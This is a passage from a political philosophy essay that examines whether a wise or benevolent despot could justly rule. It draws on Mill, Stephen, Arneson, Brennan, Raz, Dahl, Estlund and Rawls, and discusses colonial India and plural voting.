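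Mill then considers a man whom others have guided along a good path without his using any of these abilities. He asks what the man's "comparative worth as a human being" will be, and answers that it matters what people are like as well as what they do. Even if machines in human form could build our houses, fight our battles and try our legal cases, he says, it would be a considerable loss to exchange living men and women for them. His argument about this one man parallels his argument about a people under a good despot. In both, he grants that everything will turn out well and relies on a judgement of value.

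*On Liberty* also contains a passage that a defender of good despotism could quote. Mill says that even despotism doesn't have its worst effects as long as individuality exists under it, and that anything which crushes individuality is despotism, whatever it is called. He was thinking largely of custom and public opinion in England, where he believed people no longer asked what they themselves preferred. By this standard, people might develop better under a tolerant king than under an elected government among intolerant neighbours.

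In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill applies the point about practice to public business. He says it is often right to leave a task to ordinary people for the sake of their education, even though officials may do it better. He defends juries, local government, and businesses and charities run by voluntary associations partly on this ground. He adds that these are questions of development rather than liberty, since a government that takes over such work is helping people, not restraining them. So the principle in *On Liberty* that limits coercion doesn't rule out a helpful despot, and Mill has to rely on the value of practice instead. Turner, in *The Argument of Mill's On Liberty*, supports reading the book together with *Considerations on Representative Government* in this way, treating *On Liberty* as an example of the approach to designing institutions that Mill took in *Considerations*.

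Chapter V also contains what may be Mill's best reply to the claim that perfect administration makes up for a passive people. Mill imagined a government that ran the roads, railways, banks, universities and charities, and recruited the ablest people in the country to manage them. He thought the danger would grow as the system became more efficient. Everyone with talent would want to join it, and nobody outside would know enough to criticise it. Without critics of equal ability, the officials would sink into routine. The ruler couldn't correct them either. Mill said that the tsar could send any one of his officials to Siberia but couldn't govern without them or against their will, because they could quietly fail to carry out his decrees.

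If this is right, the perfect administration that Mill granted to the despot would not last. Its officials have to come from the people, and a passive people will supply fewer good ones in each generation. Mill wrote that a state that "dwarfs its men" to make them more docile can't achieve anything great with small men. This is still a reliability argument, since it predicts that the government will get worse. It would not apply to a ruler who could do without human officials, as a superintelligence might.

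### Whether private life is enough

If a despot controlled only war, taxes and law, and left science, art, work, religion and friendship alone, his subjects might not be passive. Leonhard Euler did much of the best mathematics of the eighteenth century in the service of Frederick II and the rulers of Russia, and Kant wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason* as Frederick's subject. Mill would count them among the few in each generation who think for the sake of thinking. But a surgeon, a shipbuilder or a farmer doesn't need an unusual love of thought, because their thinking has practical effects every day. Mill's own claim about what makes people think suggests that they would do plenty of it.

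Mill answers that private life exercises the mind only within a narrow range. He is right that much work is routine, but a good despot could shorten working hours or make jobs more interesting, and this might do more for most people's minds than an occasional week on a jury. Mill's answer is stronger for friendship, which teaches people to care about someone else but doesn't require them to be fair to strangers or compromise with people they dislike, as serving on a jury or council does.

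Private work also depends on public decisions. A nurse who keeps seeing children with lead poisoning, and traces it to the city's water pipes, can treat the children, but only the government can replace the pipes. In a free country she can campaign, stand for the council or help to vote it out, while under a despot she can only send in a suggestion. Mill thought that even under the most moderate despots, no one would read suggestions from people without an established reputation. A nurse who believes this will stop looking for the cause of the poisoning and only treat the children.

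But Mill has granted that the despot is all-seeing. Such a ruler would read the nurse's letter and replace the pipes within the month, whereas an elected council might ignore her for years. She would have more reason to investigate under the despot than in a democracy. Mill could reply that an all-seeing ruler would already know about the pipes, so her letter would make no difference. If her letter tells him something new, he isn't all-seeing, and he may overlook the next one. This reply works against a ruler who knows everything, but it is less effective against one who knows most things and welcomes advice, since he gives people a real reason to think and may still govern better than a parliament.

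### One vote among millions

The same question about practical effect can be raised against democracy. In a large country, one citizen's vote almost never changes who governs. Suppose a million other people vote between two candidates, each as if by tossing a fair coin. One more vote decides the result only if they tie, and the chance of a tie among *n* voters is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 1 in 1,250 for a million. If each of them is 51 per cent likely to choose the same candidate, the chance is practically zero. Most real elections fall somewhere between these cases. If people think only when they expect a practical result, a voter has little more reason to study tax policy than a despot's subject has.

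One of Mill's three answers is that a citizen can also dissent in public and persuade others, so his thinking may affect many votes besides his own. Zakaras notes that Mill wanted people to vote openly so that they would have to defend their choices. Another answer is that being a full citizen encourages people to take an interest in public affairs, whether or not their own vote decides anything. The second answer may be true, but relying on it means giving up the strict claim that people think only when their thinking might have a practical effect.

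Mill's best answer is that citizens were meant to become active mainly by taking part in public work, not by voting. He defined the best government as one in which every citizen has a voice and is, at least occasionally, called on to perform some public function in person. In a small body, one person can make a difference. English juries in Mill's day had to be unanimous, so a single juror could prevent a verdict, and one determined member of a parish body could get a road mended.

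But a despot can also set up juries and parish councils. A subject who serves on them gets nearly all the practice that a citizen of a large democracy gets, and misses only a share in the biggest decisions, which is tiny for most citizens. Mill can still object that a council under a despot exists by permission rather than by right. But to show that this affects how people develop, he has to rely on his claim that people are discouraged when they can only plead from outside the door.

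## Mill's exceptions for colonies and the less educated

Mill didn't apply his case against the good despot to everyone. Early in *On Liberty* he limits his principle to people whose faculties are mature, which excludes children and whole societies that he thought were still in their childhood. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he writes, provided that the despot aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. It stops being legitimate once people can improve through free and equal discussion. Until then, Mill says, they can only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one.

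Mill spent his career helping to run an absolute government. In 1823, at seventeen, he became a clerk at the East India Company, a trading company that ruled much of India, and by 1856 he headed his department. He worked in London and never went to India. Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, after a large rebellion, and Mill retired. Three years later, in chapter XVIII of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he defended the kind of administration he had worked for.

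### What the ruler has to teach

Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, piece together from several of Mill's books the lessons that such a ruler must teach, and their order:

1. **Obedience and steady work.** People who live by fighting and plunder must learn to accept a common authority, and then to do dull work day after day. Mill thought this nearly always took an absolute ruler, often a foreign conqueror. He even excused slavery at this very early stage, though he called its adoption in modern society a relapse into worse than barbarism.
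2. **Prudence and self-control.** A slave works only while someone is watching him. The ruler must therefore replace direct orders with general laws and leave people to manage the details. Chiu and Taylor think peasant farming at a fixed rent would teach this best. The farmer keeps whatever he grows beyond the rent, so he has a reason to plan and save. People with these habits are also harder for a demagogue to sway.
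3. **Resistance to tyranny and a sense of nationhood.** The ruler sides with ordinary people against local lords, as Mill thought the French kings had done. His subjects lose the habit of submitting to oppression, and start to think about interests larger than their village's.
4. **Taking part in government.** The ruler calls representatives together to advise him. They seldom try to block him, but they take what they learn home, and people get used to the idea that government needs consent. When a constitution gives these councils real power, the country no longer needs the despot.

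Mill never set out this sequence so neatly. The peasant farmers come from his *Principles of Political Economy*, while his own examples of the second stage were the Incas and the Jesuit missions in Paraguay. He also warned that a government can teach a people one lesson in a way that makes the next impossible. He believed this had happened in ancient Egypt and in China, where despotism helped people progress to a certain point and then stopped them because it left no room for independent minds.

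### Can despotism cure passivity?

These exceptions seem to contradict Mill's main argument that even a good despot makes people passive. If a man still can't compare two rents after twenty years under a guardian, five more years under one won't teach him how.

Mill's defence is that a despot can teach only the first lesson, obedience, by giving orders. People learn to obey by taking orders, so an absolute ruler can teach obedience to people who have never accepted any authority. Mill says that despotism does nothing for slaves except confirm them in their incapacities. From the second stage on, people learn by managing what the ruler no longer manages for them. The farmer becomes prudent because he has to run his own farm. A guardian could train the man in the same way, by handing him a weekly budget, then the rent, then the search for a job. The despot's task ends once he has handed over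 all his responsibilities.

That makes the theory consistent, but it weakens Mill's suggestion that people under a lenient despot learn less because they hold their powers only by permission. In chapter IV he says that an advisory council with no share in supreme power can give a whole people a political education. If using powers held by permission is enough to prepare people for self-government, a despot who never went past the fourth stage might have subjects almost as capable as citizens.

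### Why would he ever leave?

Chiu and Taylor find Mill least convincing on the despot's motives, though they draw one motive from his remarks about rivalry. A king who wants to weaken his nobles may free their serfs and call assemblies. Each step helps him at the time, but together they end his power. Kant thought competition between states would have the same effect, because a king who needs soldiers and taxes has to educate and consult his people.

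Russia is a fair test of Mill's argument. He wrote in 1861 that only despotic rule or a general massacre could free the Russian serfs, and Tsar Alexander II freed them that same year, after losing the Crimean War. In 1864 Alexander set up elected local councils. His son cut back the councils' powers, and Russia got a national parliament only after the revolution of 1905. Rivalry with other states pushed the tsars to make the early reforms, but they resisted a parliament, which would have taken away their power.

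Mill thought a native ruler with enough ability was a rare accident, so he put more hope in foreign rule. He argued that a more advanced nation could supply good despots continuously, and that its military strength would keep them in place long enough to finish their work. He called rulers who didn't even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

Mill's own account of India counts against both advantages. In Bengal, British officials mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landed gentry and made them owners of the land. As Chiu and Taylor recount, Mill thought the officials had hoped to create landlords like those in England but had created ones like those in Ireland, who did nothing for their estates. Mill also wrote that when Britain promised to protect Indian princes against invasion and rebellion, many of them had nothing left to fear and became extortionate or stopped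 governing. British officials had even less to fear than the princes, so Mill should have counted the officials' security as a danger too.

Mill saw that foreign rulers might not care about their subjects. He wrote that foreigners "do not feel with the people", that they tend to trust whoever is most servile, and that British settlers treated Indians as dirt under their feet. He didn't think voters in Britain could correct this, because they knew almost nothing about India. He concluded that making rulers answer to anyone except the governed is as likely to do harm as good. He proposed a permanent body of trained officials, like the East India Company's, who would be chosen by competitive examination and have no duty except to the people they governed.

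An examination tests intelligence, not goodwill, and Chiu and Taylor think Mill treated intelligence as a proxy for goodwill. They also point to *The Subjection of Women*, where Mill argues that power over dependants corrupts the men who hold it. Husbands usually have some affection for their wives, but a colonial official had less reason to care about a peasant whose language he might barely speak.

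### Who decides when people are ready?

Recent critics of Mill's imperialism include Uday Mehta and Jennifer Pitts. According to Chiu and Taylor, Mehta objects that Mill put progress before consent and based every person's rights on their people's supposed place in history. Pitts objects that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse, and offered only a rough contrast between barbarous and civilised societies. Chiu and Taylor think Mill's stages of development disprove Pitts's second objection. They also note that Mill led the campaign to prosecute Governor Eyre of Jamaica for abusing his power during an uprising there.

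But even with a more detailed path to self-government, Mill leaves the ruler to judge how far people have come along it, and gives him plenty of reasons to say they aren't ready. In chapter IV, a people can be unfit for representative government because it is too unruly or because it submits too easily, so an official could cite either riots or quiet as evidence of unfitness. The test in *On Liberty*, whether people can improve through discussion, is no easier to apply, because nobody can find out without letting them discuss things freely.

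Mill's evidence was mixed at best. He conceded that the people of an Asian village might have considerable practice in running their own affairs, and even a tolerably effective popular government. Akbar, his model despot, held debates among Muslim, Hindu, Jain and Christian scholars in the sixteenth century. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty later compared colonised peoples in Mill's theory to people sitting in a waiting room.

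Indians waited until 1947 for independence. Britain left after decades of mass protest and an exhausting war, not because its officials had decided that Indians were ready to govern themselves. Four years later India began its first general election with universal adult suffrage, although fewer than one in five Indians could read and most voters would have failed Mill's literacy requirement. A defender of Mill can say that British courts, schools and provincial assemblies had prepared them. Even so, the people in charge of that preparation were poor judges of when it was enough.

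### Evidence from national character

Mill's exception also depends on his theory that institutions form a people's character, and his evidence for that theory was weak. He called "Orientals" the most envious of all mankind, citing their moral tales and belief in the evil eye. He said the Spanish had hounded all their great men, and that despotism and Catholicism had taught the French to submit. But stories about envy are common everywhere, and plenty of people in Scotland and Ireland believed in the evil eye too. Mill did not compare peoples who differed only in how they were governed.

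Mill was also lenient toward his own country. In chapter IV he says the English are almost strangers to scrambling for public office, but in chapter XVIII he complains about people in England who want to secure the best Indian posts for their connections.

In a footnote about Spain, Mill wrote that its faults were in the past and that freedom was the cure for them. This suggests that he blamed institutions and not ancestry. It also makes his prescription for India look odd, since he treated the supposed passivity of Asians both as an effect of despotism and as a sign that they needed a despot. He partly saw this difficulty, admitting that some peoples had already learned the lessons of despotism "only too completely". He thought a good despot was almost the only hope for these peoples because they had no source of improvement of their own.

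### Extra votes for the educated

Mill made a milder exception at home. He wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class, but he thought better educated citizens should have more than one vote each. He would also have denied the vote to people who were illiterate or innumerate, paid no tax, or couldn't support themselves (Turner 2024, *What justifies electoral voice?*).

Mill argues from the example of two people who share a business. If they disagree, one has to give way, and it is better that the less wise one does. Mill says that leaving someone out of the decision altogether is an insult, but that only a fool takes offence at hearing that another person understands the matter better.

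Mill would have liked to award extra votes for education, tested directly by a national examination. Until one existed, he proposed to go by occupation. A foreman might have more votes than a labourer, and a banker more than a shopkeeper, after about three years in the job. Members of the professions and university graduates would also qualify. He thought wealth itself was an odious test, and he wanted a voluntary examination through which the poorest person could earn the same extra votes.

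Mill also limited the extra votes so that the people who held them could never outvote everyone else. Suppose a country has 900,000 voters with one vote each and 100,000 educated voters. If the educated have eight votes each, they cast 800,000 and still need allies to win. If they have ten each, they cast 1,000,000, which is enough to outvote the rest.

Many scholars have read Mill's plural voting scheme as a temporary measure to ease the way to equal votes. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government (2015)* argues that he meant it to last, and his description of equal voting as "in principle wrong" supports this reading. *J.S. Mill on Plural Voting, Competence and Participation (2003)* traces the scheme to his commitments to competent government and to the education that people get from taking part. Mill thought people learn most while they are gaining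 power and stop listening to reasons once they have all of it, so he wanted neither the educated nor the uneducated to hold complete power.

Like modern defenders of epistocracy, Mill concedes part of Plato's case. He accepts that the wiser person has a claim to more influence over common affairs. But Plato also needs the claim that the wisest should have all the power, which Mill rejects because exclusion is an insult and because people with unchecked power stop reasoning. The worry about unchecked power is a reliability argument, so it fails against a ruler who would always keep listening. The objection that exclusion is an insult still applies to such a ruler, but it is closer to the status argument than to Mill's account of passivity.

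Mill's proposed tests were poor measures of political wisdom. Giving employers extra votes would have worsened Parliament's one-sided view of strikes, which Mill himself criticised. The fairness of an examination also depends on who marks it. In the American South, white registrars used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting.

### Stephen on compulsion

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who had served on the Viceroy's Council in India, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He asked why educated Englishmen might not coerce an ignorant shopkeeper for his own good if Akbar could rightly coerce Hindu princes for theirs. Mill had distinguished between societies, but people within one society also differ in how much they learn from discussion.

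Stephen thought that compulsion had often improved people, and that without it most of them would drift into idleness. He counted neighbours' disapproval and the fear of hell as compulsion, and believed they restrained far more people than the criminal law did. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he valued liberty only for its results and compared it to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. So he wanted to weigh compulsion case by case, and he didn't always favour it. He compared regulating family life by law to removing an eyelash from someone's eye with tongs.

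The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, found Stephen inconsistent and too fond of paradox, but thought he had the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Sidgwick believed a utilitarian shouldn't lay down absolute practical rules, as Mill had done in *On Liberty* but not in *Considerations on Representative Government*. The Spectator's reviewer was less impressed with Stephen, and argued that an action is free if it comes from deliberate, rational choice, and that a faint fear someone has long considered interferes with this much less than a sudden one. This helps explain how compulsion can sometimes improve people without making them passive. A father who knows he will be fined if his daughter misses school can still think about how to get her there.

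Stephen is right that compulsion can improve people. Children who are required by law to go to school do learn to read. But an elected parliament can pass that law as easily as a despot can, so his objection weakens Mill's rule against paternalism more than Mill's argument about who should govern. Stephen's case for British rule in India didn't depend on the despot eventually becoming unnecessary. In a letter to *The Times* in 1883, he described that rule as an absolute government founded on conquest, not consent.

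### When a temporary despot would be believable

Mill required the despot to leave eventually, but he gave Indians no date, no agreed test of readiness and no judge except the ruling country. Courts in many places handle a smaller version of this problem when they appoint a guardian for an adult. The court decides whether the adult needs a guardian and which decisions the guardian may make. The guardian has to account for the money, and the adult can ask the court to end the arrangement. If the guardian says the adult isn't ready, the court can hear other witnesses.

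A ruler who claimed to be preparing people for self-government would be believable under similar conditions:

- He says in advance what the people lack and what would show that they have learned it.
- Someone who gains nothing from prolonging his rule judges the result.
- He can't take back powers that he has handed over.
- His rule ends on a fixed date unless the outside judge extends it.
- The people can publish, organise and appeal, so that they can dispute his reports.

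Something like this happened in Italian Somaliland. In 1949 the United Nations decided that the territory should become independent after ten years of preparation. Italy governed it under UN supervision from 1950 and left on schedule in 1960. Elected governments ruled Somalia until a military coup in 1969, so the deadline ended Italian rule but couldn't guarantee that the preparation had worked.

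Italy kept to the date partly because it answered to an organisation it didn't control. If a ruler were too powerful for any outside body to remove, his subjects would have only his word that he meant to leave.

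## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Plato, Mill and Stephen all thought that people who judge public affairs better have some claim to more political power. Since the mid-twentieth century, liberal and democratic philosophers have argued about whether better judgment supports such a claim. Someone can accept that a few people know best what a government should do and still ask how that knowledge could give them a right to rule.

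Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes legitimacy from authority, both of which a right to rule might include. A state is legitimate if the way it arrived at its commands entitles it to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands create duties, so that people do wrong by disobeying. A good despot might be entitled to enforce a quarantine even if nobody had a duty to stay indoors merely because he ordered it.

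### Choosing rulers by results

The strongest modern case for the wise ruler comes from instrumentalism about democracy, the view that a form of government can be justified only by the quality of its results. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) opens with a line from Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character says that things belong to people who are good for them. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson 2019) treats political power the same way. It calls any regime a tool and judges it entirely by its consequences compared with those of the available alternatives. Arneson says that someone defending an undemocratic government for Canada would need to show only that it would do a bit better than anything else Canada could have, not that it would govern well.

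Arneson's main example is five strangers stuck on a mountain slope so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are beginners. The beginners propose that all five vote on the route, since the choice affects them all equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, even when they use their greater strength to get their way. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

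He then changes the example to meet objections. High stakes might hide a weak right to vote, so he makes the slope gentler, where a wrong turn means only broken bones or another night in the cold. To answer the objection that the example shows only that emergencies are special, he makes the mountain so tall that the five spend their lives climbing down it. He also lets the beginners untie themselves and go down alone at their own risk, so the reason for overruling them is to protect the others on the rope, not paternalism.

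A second example is meant to show that people can have a duty to obey. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have the training to organise a rescue. The rest have a duty to help, and they can only help effectively by following orders. Arneson extends this to the state, arguing that people have a duty to support a working government because anarchy is dangerous. If only an undemocratic government could work, which he calls a "big if", they would have a duty to support it.

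Bambrough's objection to Plato's pilot applies to both examples, because the climbers share a goal, as do the rescuers, but citizens often don't. The examples are stronger evidence that people have no right to vote on every question than that anyone should be allowed to decide them all.

Arneson thinks that nobody, experts included, has a right to power, and that a society should distribute it in whatever way works best. Experts might make better laws and still leave people with worse lives, if voting makes citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. So an instrumentalist who agreed with Mill that despotism makes people passive could reject even a despot who administered perfectly. Arneson supports democracy on instrumental grounds, though he wonders whether voters will accept the sacrifices needed to limit climate change.

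Arneson also points out that the right rulers would be hard to find. An examination can identify people who know a lot and reason well about means, but such people can serve bad ends as easily as good ones, and nobody knows how to write a neutral test for a sense of justice. The alternative is to pick a theory of justice first and give power to a party committed to it. Arneson imagines a party that follows the liberal philosopher John Rawls in everything except democracy. It protects speech, conscience and personal property, gives talented people of every class the same chance of rising in its ranks, and hears petitions from people outside it. Arneson says the party should give up power if it could keep it only through repression. But the party itself would decide whether that was the case, and its subjects would have no legal way to remove it.

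### Brennan's competent electorate

Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, defends a milder departure from democracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that nobody should enforce a jury's verdict if the jurors slept through the evidence or convicted a man because they disliked his face. He thinks citizens have the same complaint as that defendant when ignorant or prejudiced voters choose the people who will tax and imprison them. He infers that everyone has a right to competent political decisions. He sees democracy as a tool for making those decisions, like a hammer, and thinks we should replace it if we find a better one.

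The replacement he has in mind is epistocracy, which gives extra political power to people who know more. People might have to pass a test to vote, or those who pass might get extra votes, as Mill proposed. A council of people who had passed a demanding exam could veto laws but not make them. Another scheme lets everyone vote, gives voters a quiz on basic political facts, and uses statistics to estimate how the same public would have voted if it had been better informed.

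None of this amounts to despotism, because an epistocracy could keep its courts, bill of rights and regular elections, and anyone who passed the test could join the electorate. But the jury argument is a case only against incompetent decisions, so it gives the subjects of a ruler who always decides competently and in good faith no grounds for complaint. To object to such a ruler, Brennan would have to return to the reliability argument and doubt that the ruler exists or would last.

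### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave the wise ruler a better argument than the analogy with doctors and pilots. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority serves people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions:

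- **The normal justification thesis.** A person would act better on the reasons that apply to her anyway if she tried to follow the authority's directives than if she didn't.
- **The independence condition.** On the matter in question, it is better for her to act on those reasons than to decide for herself.

Suppose a mother has reason to give her feverish child enough medicine but not too much. She will do this more reliably by following the official dosage than by working out the dose herself, and nothing important is lost if she follows it. Both conditions hold, so the directive binds her and replaces her own calculation instead of being one more thing to weigh. A matchmaker who could find her a better husband than she would choose might also meet the first condition, but he would fail the second, because choosing her own husband matters more than getting the best one.

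On this view, authority varies from person to person. Raz thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, even though it had authority over her neighbours. He also held that people must be able to find out that an authority meets the conditions, so a ruler whose wisdom nobody could detect would have no authority.

Mill's all-seeing monarch would meet the first condition for every subject and every question, since he knows more than the pharmacologist does. Only the independence condition could limit his authority. It plainly covers marriage, friendship and religion. It is harder to apply to war and taxes, because even in a democracy a citizen decides those with millions of others and may be outvoted. Anyone who uses the condition against a despot must argue that a people can have the same interest in deciding for itself as a woman has in choosing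 her husband.

Critics have also doubted that helping people to act well is enough for authority. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, reports Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish authority from expertise clearly enough. I might do better by following all of a good financial adviser's recommendations, and I may be a fool if I don't, but I don't owe her obedience. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise finds the normal justification thesis inadequate as a test for political authorities. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz can't explain why democratic decisions might bind people independently of their results, though an instrumentalist would deny that they do.

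### Dahl against the guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that rule by experts had always been democracy's main rival. He gave it two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* (1989) and called it guardianship, after Plato's guardians. His *On Democracy* (1998) restates the case fairly. The guardians can promise to give everyone's good equal weight and claim only to know better how to achieve it.

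Dahl replies that taking an expert's advice differs from giving the expert the final say. A doctor may recommend an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. A state also enforces its decisions with prison and sometimes death, which a doctor can't do.

He then argues that governing isn't a science. Policy decisions require ethical judgements and trade-offs, such as weighing wilderness against miners' jobs, or benefits for the old against costs to the young. Facts can inform these judgements but never settle them. Even when people agree on a goal, they are often unsure how to reach it.

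Dahl (1985) argues that the hardest questions about nuclear weapons are moral, even though these weapons look like the best case for guardians, because the subject is technical and mistakes could kill millions. He made the argument in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, then a military dictatorship. The questions include whether it is ever right to start a nuclear war or to risk one by threatening it, what the missiles may be aimed at, whether we should destroy an enemy's cities if it has already destroyed ours, and when it would be better to surrender. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

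Finally, guardians must be incorruptible as well as knowledgeable, and someone must choose the first guardians and their successors, and remove the bad ones. Dahl concludes that no adults are so clearly better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority over the state.

This cautious conclusion doesn't require everyone to be equally good at politics. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills which some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could agree and still deny that the difference is ever large or certain enough to justify giving those people complete control. But most of his argument is about the guardians we could actually get. Trade-offs need moral judgement, so a physicist may be bad at them, but this doesn't show that nobody could be reliably good at them. If we stipulate a ruler with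 excellent moral judgement who will never become corrupt, Dahl's remaining point is the one about the operation, that the person whose life it is should have the final say.

### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are moral experts who know better which ones they are. But he denies that this expertise gives them authority over the rest of us. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), written in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more votes.

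Estlund thinks nobody has legitimate power to coerce others without a justification that every reasonable, or "qualified", point of view could accept, so the extra premise needed to connect knowledge with power must pass that test. The test ignores mad or vicious objections, but reasonable people can doubt that economists or graduates are wiser on the whole. Graduates may know more history but also share the prejudices of their class, including some that no one has noticed yet. Estlund argues in his Cato Unbound essay that the possibility of reasonable doubt is enough to defeat the premise, even if the doubters are mistaken.

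Estlund thinks democracy needs more than fairness to justify it. Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, but he thinks we would reject it because it would decide badly. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a procedure must do better than chance, and that among procedures that all reasonable people could accept, we should choose the one that decides best. He thinks this will be some form of democracy, even if a few wise people would decide better.

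Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's defence of democracy was close to circular, because if everyone who doubts the experts counts as reasonable, the experts are bound to fail the test of general acceptability. A reasonable person, he added, might equally object to being ruled by a majority that knows nothing about trade.

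Estlund's defence is that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that someone else is a better judge, whereas rule by the wise does. This creates a presumption in favour of equality, and the dispute is over whether that is justified. Democracies rank people's judgement when they deny the vote to children, and most of us don't think a clever fourteen-year-old's objection is enough to make this wrong. So some comparisons of competence must be acceptable, and Estlund has to show that comparisons between adults are different in kind.

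*Authority and Expertise* offers another reply to epistocracy, which doesn't deny that experts exist or use a special test of acceptability. On this account, an expert's authority can only be justified as a correction for the subject's unreliability, so that justification fails if the subject's policy of obeying brings back very similar problems. Suppose a man judges economic policy badly because he believes whoever flatters him. If he resolves to obey an economist, he'll probably choose one who flatters him. This is a serious difficulty when subjects have to recognise the expert for themselves, but it wouldn't affect a ruler whose wisdom was obvious even to people with poor judgement.

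### A ruler who is right 99 times in 100

Suppose, for illustration, that a country faces a hundred yes-or-no decisions on matters such as war, taxes, schools and dams. A wise ruler would get 99 right, an elected assembly 80, and an ordinary citizen deciding alone 60.

The ruler easily meets Raz's first condition, because the citizen would act on better reasons by following him than by following her own judgement. The assembly meets it too, since it is right 80 times out of 100 and she is right only 60. The condition compares an authority with the person under it, not with a rival authority. To choose between the ruler and the assembly, we have to go back to the condition's purpose, which is to help people act on the reasons they have. The ruler looks much better for that purpose, because he makes one mistake for every twenty the assembly makes.

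Under the independence condition, if ten of the hundred decisions are about what people should believe or whom they may marry, neither the ruler nor the assembly has authority over those ten, however good its judgement. On the other ninety, the ruler could expect to make about one mistake and the assembly eighteen. Raz's test therefore favours the ruler on most public questions, unless a people's interest in deciding for itself outweighs the benefit of seventeen fewer mistakes.

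An instrumentalist would want to know how much harm the mistakes do. If the assembly's twenty mistakes are bad laws that it later repeals, and the ruler's one mistake is a war, the number of mistakes is a poor guide to who does more harm. If the assembly's mistakes are all equally harmful, the ruler does more harm in total when his one mistake is more than twenty times as harmful as each of them. Arneson would also consider how each system affects the citizens' characters before giving a verdict.

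Estlund's test gives a different result. Somebody has to score the hundred decisions to establish that the ruler got 99 of them right. A pacifist and a general will score the same war differently, and so will a socialist and a libertarian scoring the same tax. If reasonable people can dispute the score, the ruler can't use it to justify his power over them, even though the score is correct. Peter similarly argues that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. The assembly can meet Estlund's test without proving that its members are wiser than anyone else, as long as there is a generally acceptable reason to think that it does better than tossing a coin, which would get about 50 decisions right.

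Raz's and Estlund's tests differ on whether a ruler who judges better must also be able to justify his claim to people who reasonably doubt it. Raz requires that people be able to discover that the ruler judges better, but he thinks a stubborn minority who could have discovered it and didn't are still bound. Estlund thinks the ruler's claim fails if their doubts are reasonable.

Suppose that all hundred decisions are about dams. The ruler says which ones will burst, and everyone sees at the next flood whether he was right. After fifty years, no reasonable person could deny his record, and Estlund's objection to giving him the final say about dams becomes much weaker. Estlund told Caplan that "What makes you boss?" wasn't a rhetorical question, and that it could have a satisfactory answer in some cases.

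This limits Estlund's argument against the perfect despot described at the beginning, whom everyone knows to be perfect. If nobody could reasonably doubt his wisdom or goodwill, citizens lose the usual reason for rejecting his claim to rule. A citizen might admit that the ruler is always right and still object to having a master. If that objection is reasonable, the ruler still fails Estlund's test, but only because of the status argument.

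### Rawls on self-respect

Rawls accepted more of Plato's comparison between a state and a ship than most democrats would. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), discussing Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, he said that passengers let the captain steer because they think he knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. He thought that, to the extent that a state resembles a ship, unequal votes might be perfectly just, provided the educated used their extra votes for everyone's benefit, including those with fewer votes.

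But Rawls also thought that self-government does more than produce good laws. He counted self-respect among the most important goods that a society distributes. He meant a person's secure sense that her plans are worth carrying out, and her confidence that she can carry them out. In a just society, he argued, people get this from publicly having the same basic rights as everyone else, so they don't need to look to income or rank for it. A law that gave some citizens fewer political rights would publicly mark them as inferior.

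This explains well why it hurts to be left out when others aren't, as Black Americans and women were. It applies less clearly to a despotism in which everyone but the ruler has the same rights. A woman who has no vote isn't marked as inferior to her neighbours if none of them has one either. Arneson imagines a leader who holds all political power and uses it to keep everybody else on equal terms. Brennan makes a related reply about epistocracy, arguing that people feel insulted by losing the vote because their culture treats it as a sign of full membership. A culture could stop treating it that way, he argues, just as most people don't feel degraded by lacking a plumber's licence.

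Rawls could answer that political power is unlike plumbing, because the person who holds it can change the terms on which everyone else lives. This is plausible, but it moves the argument from how subjects feel to whether they really have a lower standing, which they could have without feeling it. If the argument were only that subjects need self-respect as a psychological good, a despot could in principle find another way to supply it.

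In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described a type of society close to good despotism, which he called a benevolent absolutism. It is peaceful and honours most human rights but, as Huseby summarises, denies its members any meaningful role in political decisions. Rawls held that such a society has a right to defend itself, but that it isn't "well-ordered" and so doesn't belong among the peoples in good standing.

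Rawls set a low standard for a meaningful role. He accepted an undemocratic society as "decent" if it consulted the groups its people belonged to, allowed dissent, and made officials give dissenters a serious reply. Mill's lenient despot, who allows a free press and elected councils, might meet this standard if he were bound to listen. The ruler of a benevolent absolutism may treat his subjects very well, but nothing obliges him to hear them or explain himself.

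### The Tale of the Slave

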